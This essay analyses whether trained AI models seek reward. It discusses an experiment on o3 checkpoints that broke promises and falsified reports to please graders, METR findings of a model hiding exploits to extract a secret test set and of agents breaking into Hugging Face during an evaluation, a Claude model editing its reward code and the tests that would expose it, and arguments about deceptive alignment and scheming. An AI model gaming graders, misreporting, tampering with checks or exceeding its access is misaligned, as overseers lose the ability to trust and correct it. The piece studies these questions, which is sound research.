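The last result looks like a success for safety training, but the study that OpenAI published does not establish what the model learned. It may have learned to report honestly for the right reasons, or it may have learned what the grader rewards in such a scenario and stopped writing about it. The contrastive method could help to separate these explanations, since a model that follows the grader should start falsifying reports again if it came to believe that graders reward falsification. This would require running the experiment on o3 after safety training, whereas Højmark and colleagues used only checkpoints from before it.

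Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down.

### What a model means by "reward"

Some of o3's reasoning refers to reward directly, including plans to maximise the final reward of a conversation. Turner gives four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems talk about reward. It may want reward as a means to something else. Or it may want reward for its own sake, which is the only one of the four possibilities he argued against in 2022.

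The metagaming study gives a reason to be cautious about saying that a model acts on what it thinks its grader rewards. In one scenario, a model privately answers a survey about its wish for power and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, o3 reasoned about a growing range of things that might earn reward, but the rate at which it misled the board was about the same at the end as at the start. The researchers also say that they can't tell why a model took a misaligned action just by reading the reasoning that precedes it.

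The contrastive experiment addresses part of this problem by changing what the model believes about graders and measuring how often it breaks promises. If the model's talk of graders were only a pattern of speech, changing those beliefs should not affect how often it does so. The large gap in the late checkpoint is therefore evidence that the model is not merely repeating such talk. However, the same gap would appear if the model had absorbed the idea that AI systems chase reward and was acting on it.

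Loose usage is harder to rule out. A model might want to do the task well and take the grader's standards as the best guide to what "well" means, as a student might follow a marking scheme without caring about marks. This is plausible for quotation marks. It fits the promise-breaking scenario less well, because the documents also described developers who considered a broken promise a failure. A model that simply wanted to do good work would have had to choose the grader's standard over the developers'. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two remaining readings, which both involve a real concern with reward.

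### Awareness that the model doesn't put into words

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders in a network's activations. Anthropic has reported such searches in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each Claude model before release. Højmark and colleagues report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

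Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from other environments, and that this distinction became stronger during training. When its researchers pushed the model's activations away from the representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was helping to earn reward. But Anthropic describes the changes as mostly superficial, such as fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. It saw no dramatic increase in misaligned behaviour, and the representation was less active in deployment than in training.

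*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of an experiment by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), classes these findings as evidence of awareness rather than measurements of reward-seeking. A person can know that an examiner will read an essay without writing it to please the examiner. The intervention on Fable 5 shows that the awareness affected what the model did, which the 5 per cent figure does not show.

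A model's actions alone can suggest that it is targeting its grader. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret test set. METR also concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

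### Turner's test for a reward optimiser

None of these models rewrote its own reward. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known experiment on that behaviour. The researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery, and then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed this. A model that hadn't been through the series never altered its reward in 100,000 trials.

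Turner cites this experiment as evidence that models seldom tamper with reward, and gives the count as 8 in 33,000. The paper's figure is 45, still only about 0.14 per cent, so the correction barely affects his argument. The comparison with the untrained model matters more, because it shows that learning to exploit milder flaws can make tampering more likely without any training on tampering itself.

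Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. He has also said that a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would refute this prediction if it described a system that meets three conditions.

| Condition | Do the o3 results meet it? |
|---|---|
| Given a clear choice, the system picks more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time across diverse tasks | Not shown; one scenario comes close |
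| The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of maximising it | Probably |
| The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward | No |

The 87 per cent should not count as passing the threshold in the first condition, because in those runs the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the dishonest action served both reward and the task. The opposite case is closer to what Turner asks for. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke its promise in only 9 per cent of runs. In the rest, it passed up the action that would have completed the task.

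A model might keep its promise because it values honesty, but the same checkpoint broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when it held the opposite belief about what its grader rewards, so honesty can't be the whole explanation. However, the evidence comes from only two scenarios, one about promises and one about falsified reports, which is not a diverse set of tasks.

The second condition is probably met, because the grader's influence grew during a run of ordinary reinforcement learning and the documents contained no examples of a model chasing reward. Some doubt remains because the experiment needed extra finetuning to reveal the behaviour. The third condition clearly fails, because a model that breaks a promise to satisfy a grader is trying to earn a good score without tampering with the machinery that produces it.

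That condition is stricter than Turner's definition. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) requires only that a reward optimiser reliably choose reward over the task. In 2025 Turner still counted a model as optimising reward if it chose actions because they maximise reward, whether or not it tampered with the reward signal. He added that nobody had experimental data on reward optimisation without tampering, but the contrastive experiment now provides some. A later result could meet the 2022 definition without refuting the prediction, so anyone who cites the prediction as unrefuted should say that it concerns interference with the reward signal.

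If someone does find a system that meets all three conditions, Turner would want to know whether reinforcement learning made it pursue reward or whether it was acting out what it had read about AI systems. As evidence that reinforcement learning was the cause, he would accept a replication in a model whose training text didn't mention AI, a result that persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

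The o3 experiment can't settle this, because o3 learned about graders and reward from text before its reinforcement learning began. However, the early and late checkpoints share that pretraining, so it can't by itself explain why the gap grew from one to the other. Reinforcement learning must have contributed, even if it only strengthened an idea already in the text.

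## Arguments about learned goals that change the meaning of "optimise"

Højmark and colleagues had to finetune 144 copies of o3's checkpoints to learn something about what one model acts on. Several well-known arguments are about trained systems in general and use no experiments. They start from the fact that training optimises a policy for something, and end with a claim about what the policy itself tries to achieve.

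The labels below show what "optimise", "maximise" or "minimise" means in each premise: *selection* by training, a good *score* on a given function and distribution, or a *motive* behind the policy's actions, whether that motive is to get reward, reduce loss or do something else.

### "Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so the agent will seek reward"

1. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters so that its reward rises. (*Selection*)
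2. If training goes well, the policy gets close to the highest possible reward on its training tasks. (*Score*)
3. So the trained policy maximises reward. (*Score* if this repeats premise 2, *motive* if it is to support the conclusion)
4. So the policy will seek reward in new situations, and will take control of the reward mechanism if it can. (*Motive*)

The meaning of "optimise" changes in step 3. The corridor agent satisfies the first two premises and maximises reward in the sense that it scores highly, but it can't seek anything because it is only a single logit.

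Research papers encourage the idea that a trained agent wants reward by saying that its job is to maximise reward. That may be a fair description of its job, but an employee can have the job of raising sales without wanting to raise them. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* goes further, saying that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal, and that such systems tend towards wireheading as they become more intelligent. Turner calls this nonsense, because in modern methods reward controls the strength of parameter updates. One reader defended Bostrom by arguing that the book names the algorithms he had in mind, and REINFORCE isn't among them. "Seeks to maximise" can be literally true of a system whose programmers wrote a planner that searches for reward, but it is true because of the planner, and learning from reward would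 not have been enough to make it true.

Turner and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, disagreed about this step. Turner reports that Bengio showed a slide at an alignment workshop which Turner took to mean that trained agents will maximise reward, and that Bengio was incredulous when he disagreed. A reader of this account suggested that Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy that maximises reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy tries to maximise it, in which case they could both be right. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that trained policies would maximise reward outside their training distribution. He added that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that Turner couldn't reconcile with the slides.

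In what appears to be the same talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio (2023) says that if an AI understands its reward as what happens when people press "plus one" on a keyboard, it might take control of the keyboard and then stop people from interfering. He calls this a cartoon scenario. An audience member objected that an AI that treated the key presses as evidence about what people want would be foolish to take over its only source of evidence. Bengio, citing an argument by Michael Cohen, replied that even an AI that reasons this way could settle on the wrong hypothesis. Both speakers assume that the AI has beliefs about where its reward comes from, but the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't include such beliefs.

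A later paper shows how easily these senses of "optimise" are confused. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that self-preservation combined with reward tampering is provably the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible. This is a claim about scores, because it ranks strategies by how much reward they earn. They also warn that a trained AI's internal goal may not match the goal used to train it at all, in which case the AI may not follow the reward-maximising strategy. In December 2025, Turner was still attributing to Bengio the argument that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, but that argument is inconsistent with the paper's warning.

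Turner makes the same charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), citing his 2022 "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", but the list contradicts the charge. Item 16 says that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't by itself create an AI that represents that function and keeps pursuing it in new conditions. Items 18 and 20 describe the disaster that would follow if an AI did maximise its reward signal or its operators' ratings, but they don't claim that training would produce such an AI.

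Item 19 comes closest to what Turner describes. Yudkowsky writes there that current methods, insofar as they work at all, can on paper align an AI only with direct functions of its sensory data and reward. He adds that a powerful AI that optimised any of these would kill everyone to keep control of its reward button. Turner objects that nobody knows how to make an AI care about its sensory data or its reward either. This is a good objection, and it agrees with item 17, where Yudkowsky writes that nobody has a general method for putting particular inner properties into a system. But it doesn't show that Yudkowsky argued from the definition of reinforcement learning.

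The argument becomes valid with an extra premise about what training tends to find:

1. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's parameters so that its reward rises. (*Selection*)
2. Policies with several different motives would earn high reward on these tasks. (*Score*)
3. **Extra premise:** this training run is more likely to arrive at a policy motivated by reward than at any of the others combined. (*Selection* of a *motive*)
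4. So the trained policy is probably motivated by reward. (*Motive*)

The extra premise may be true of only some training runs. Faulty graders and varied tasks make it more plausible, and the grader's growing influence on o3 is some evidence for a weaker version.

### "The model learned to predict text, so that is what it wants"

1. Developers adjusted the model's parameters to lower its loss in predicting text. (*Selection*)
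2. The model has a low loss on text like its training data. (*Score*)
3. So the model minimises prediction error. (*Score*, sliding into *motive*)
4. So the model wants to predict text accurately. (*Motive*)

It is easy to miss the slide from what a model was trained to do to what it wants, because "developers trained the model to predict text" describes the developers' purpose. Training also gives an image classifier a low error rate, but Hubinger and colleagues note that such a classifier generally does no optimising of its own. Few people would conclude that it wants to recognise cats.

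A language model with the goal of predicting accurately would have a reason to steer conversations towards easily predicted text, such as a recital of the alphabet. Pretraining never rewards steering, because the next token comes from the recorded text whatever the model predicted. This removes the most obvious way for training to strengthen such a motive, though it doesn't rule one out.

People can also predict a model's outputs without assuming it has this motive. When Turner asked Christiano whether he was claiming that GPT-3 is inner-aligned to its training objective, Christiano answered by describing how he predicts GPT-3's outputs. To do this, he only has to assume that training made the model score well on a certain distribution.

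Developers who train a model "to be helpful" hope that the grader measures helpfulness, but training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. MIRI's list points out that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learned exactly what they reward would learn those errors too. Ratings also don't establish motive, since a model with excellent ratings could be motivated by helping people, by pleasing raters, or by neither.

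To conclude that the model wants to help, one must also assume that the grader's scores track helpfulness closely and that training produces a motive to help more readily than the other mechanisms that would earn the same scores. For text prediction, one must assume that training tends to produce a mechanism that chooses its outputs for their accuracy. Even then, Kokotajlo's question about GPT-3's base objective would leave open what accuracy means on a new prompt. Without these assumptions, one can conclude only that the model will usually predict well, or give answers that raters like, on inputs similar to those in training.

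The argument that a chatbot wants to help because it was trained to help rests on the same inference as the argument that an agent must want reward because it was trained on reward, though the first tends to reassure people and the second tends to alarm them. Anyone who rejects the inference about reward can't use it to show that a chatbot wants to help.

### "Evolution selected humans for fitness, and humans pursue other things"

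1. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness. (*Selection* among genomes over many generations)
2. Humans pursue food, friendship and much else, and rarely pursue fitness as such. (*Motive*)
3. Training selects a network for low loss. (*Selection* by repeated adjustment of one set of parameters)
4. So trained networks will have goals other than low loss. (*Motive*)

This argument separates selection from motive at the start, but the meaning of "selected" changes from differential reproduction in premise 2 to gradient descent in premise 3. The conclusion then assumes that what happened in one process will happen in the other.

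The evolution analogy works as a counterexample, which is how Turner uses it. If strong selection for something always produced creatures that pursued it, people would pursue genetic fitness. Hubinger and colleagues use the analogy to show how the difference between the two objectives can matter in new conditions. People can plan, so they do things that evolution never tested, such as building computers, and some of their plans, such as not having children, reduce their genetic fitness. But Hubinger and colleagues say the analogy wouldn't survive intense scrutiny, and they offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

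An existence proof doesn't establish that trained networks *will* have goals other than low loss, or that they will have goals at all. Evolution also produced plants, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as following heuristics without trying to achieve anything. Nor does the proof identify which goals will result. An observer who knew only that evolution selected for fitness could not have worked out that people would end up caring about music. Goals other than low loss can also be good. A model might care about honesty for its own sake, for example, and its developers may welcome that. An argument that ends in disaster needs a separate premise that the goals will be harmful.

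In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky draws the stronger conclusion that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will. He calls evolution the only known case in which an outer optimisation process produced general intelligence. He says that people stayed roughly aligned with reproductive fitness even after the invention of farming, then quickly diverged from it during a burst of technology that included contraception. He also argues, without relying on the analogy, that training corrects wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but doesn't correct a goal that fits the loss on every training example and differs from it elsewhere.

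The mechanism is sound, and the agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun are a small example of it. But it implies only that training doesn't correct such a goal, and a network may have learned the intended goal anyway. Turner adds that an AI that came to value the right thing early would try to protect that value from later training, much as his trash-collecting robot avoids its reward button, though he doesn't claim that this is a conclusive argument for safety.

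The main objection to the evolution analogy is that a closer one is learning within a human lifetime, when people's values develop from the brain's reward signals. Turner argues that lifetime learning is more informative about AI because it also proceeds by many local updates within a single system, and that wherever it differs from training a network, evolution nearly always differs more. Lifetime learning has also happened billions of times, in slightly different conditions, which weakens the claim that evolution is the only case. Yudkowsky anticipated that readers would point to differences between evolution and gradient descent, and complained that they give great weight to other evidence that doesn't include an outer process producing general intelligence. Lifetime learning isn't a clean example of such a process either, because evolution supplied the structure a child's brain starts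 with.

The analogy with how people learn from reward is closer, but it gives a less definite answer. In the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader thought an AI was as unlikely to care about literal reward as people were to spend their days copying their own DNA in test tubes. Another replied that many people would try stimulating their own reward circuits if they could do it reliably, and that those who avoid drugs may do so largely because drugs are a poor way to get reward over a lifetime. A third pointed to obesity as a milder case, since manufacturers have learned to make food more rewarding than anything people ate before the twentieth century. So people's aims bear some relation to the reward they learn from, but the readers disagreed about how close it is.

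Without extra premises, the argument shows only that a network's low loss doesn't guarantee that it pursues low loss. The stronger claim that trained networks *will* have other goals also requires that they have goals at all, that several goals fit the training data equally well, and that training favours a goal other than low loss. Evidence for these premises has to come from the training of networks.

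### Deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned policy performs well in training only as a means to some other goal. Suppose a policy wants to make as many paperclips as possible and understands that it is in training. If it makes paperclips now, gradient descent will change its goal. If it does what the training rewards, it may keep its goal and get a chance to act on it after deployment. An argument from this possibility to an actual model might run as follows:

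1. Training favours policies with low loss. (*Selection*)
2. A policy with some other goal that understands training will keep its loss low as a means to that goal. (*Motive*)
3. Such a policy will therefore have a low loss. (*Score*)
4. This model has a low loss. (*Score*)
5. So this model is keeping its loss low as a means to some other goal. (*Motive*)

The fifth step infers a motive from a score, as does the reassuring argument that a model with low loss must share its developers' goals.

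Low loss can't count against deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned policy would also have a low loss. For the same reason, it gives no support to deceptive alignment over the hypothesis that the policy cares about its task. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. With invented starting probabilities, the effect of observing a low loss looks like this:

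| Kind of policy | Probability before | Chance that it has a low loss | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the task | 0.60 | 1 | 0.789 |
| Deceptively aligned | 0.10 | 1 | 0.132 |
| Often fails at the task | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.079 |

The observation makes an incompetent policy less probable, so deceptive alignment becomes slightly more probable. But a policy that cares about the task is still six times as probable as a deceptive one.

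A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense of a policy that seeks reward as a means to later power, might not match a loyal policy exactly. Carlsmith argues that hiding an ability, or planting a flaw in its developers' code for later use, will usually reduce its reward somewhat. A very low loss could in principle be weak evidence against a schemer of this kind, but developers often don't know how well the model could have done. A schemer that fears being caught may also avoid such acts until it is confident of success, which makes its behaviour in training more like an ordinary reward-seeker's.

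Evidence has to come from elsewhere. A model can't be deceptively aligned unless it understands that it is in training. Even if it does, and has goals that extend beyond the episode, playing along may not be a good way to achieve them, so premise 2 also needs support. Carlsmith expects honest tests to work less well on schemers than on reward-seekers. A schemer offered free use of an isolated computer cluster may want something the cluster can't provide, or expect to gain more by waiting, so good behaviour in such a test would be only weak evidence that a model isn't a schemer.

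### What counting arguments add

Since low loss doesn't separate the hypotheses, people who expect deceptive alignment need a reason to give it a high probability in advance. Counting arguments try to provide one. Carlsmith discusses a version in which a policy that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will seek reward as a means to that goal. The argument concludes that "more" schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to find a schemer.

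Suppose that 1,000 policies would earn full reward: one whose goal is to do the task, one whose goal is to get reward, and 998 schemers with different long-term goals. If training is equally likely to find any of them, the chance of getting a schemer is 99.8 per cent. This result depends entirely on the policies being equally likely. Suppose instead that each extra bit needed to specify a policy halves the chance that training finds it, and that each schemer takes ten bits more than either of the other two policies. Each schemer is then 1/1,024 as likely as either of those two, and the chance of getting a schemer falls to about 33 per cent, though neither this assumption nor the first is based on measurements of a network.

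In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner endorses a reply that applies the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. Researchers trained a network on 992 problems in adding two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the training problems right has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to solve them.

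A reader of Turner's essay replied that the people best known for counting arguments, such as Hubinger, don't endorse counting functions. Hubinger has said that his arguments count parameter settings, or concern the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter computer programs more weight. Counting parameter settings is a better approach, since many settings can implement the same function, and Turner cites some evidence that a function's share of the settings approximates the chance that training finds it. But according to Turner, Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to count them effectively. Turner considers the Solomonoff prior even less relevant, because it is about programs in general rather than neural networks.

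In the repaired argument, policies with different motives would all earn high reward, training finds each kind in proportion to some stated measure, and schemers make up most of the total by that measure. The repair requires choosing a measure and giving evidence that real training follows it. Turner concludes that the prominent counting arguments provide practically no evidence of scheming. He says their failure doesn't show that scheming is impossible, but he thinks its probability falls substantially once people stop relying on them. How far it should fall depends on a person's other reasons for expecting scheming.

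### Christiano's worst-case approach

To predict a particular kind of motive, each of these arguments needs a premise about which policies training tends to find. Paul Christiano explained in his exchange with Turner why the Alignment Research Center was trying to do without such a premise. It was looking for training strategies for which nobody could tell a plausible story about the resulting AI taking creative and coherent actions to kill people. A strategy fails this standard if such a story exists, even if the story is unlikely to come true.

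Christiano considered it plausible that gradient descent would find a system that reasons explicitly about how to achieve a low loss. A strategy has a problem if such a system would be lethal under it. He found it equally plausible that gradient descent would find a system that works in a completely different way and can't even be described as pursuing goals, so a strategy that relies on the system having goals, even good ones, also has a problem. This rules out relying on Turner's plan to grow good values inside an agent, or on the plan Turner criticises, which is to find an objective that is safe to maximise.

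The approach avoids the dispute over what training usually produces. A strategy that met the standard would be safe whether trained policies pursued reward, pursued the task, schemed or had no goals. Nobody would therefore need to choose a measure over policies or decide how much people resemble networks.

In exchange, it rules out methods that work only because training tends to go well. Suppose networks trained on honest answers nearly always become honest, for reasons nobody understands. A developer could reasonably rely on this after enough testing, but the method still wouldn't meet Christiano's standard if someone could describe a plausible way for it to produce a dangerous liar. He acknowledged that most people consider the goal completely hopeless. The standard also yields no probabilities, so a company deciding whether to release a model it has already trained by an ordinary method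 would learn only that the method has a plausible way to fail.
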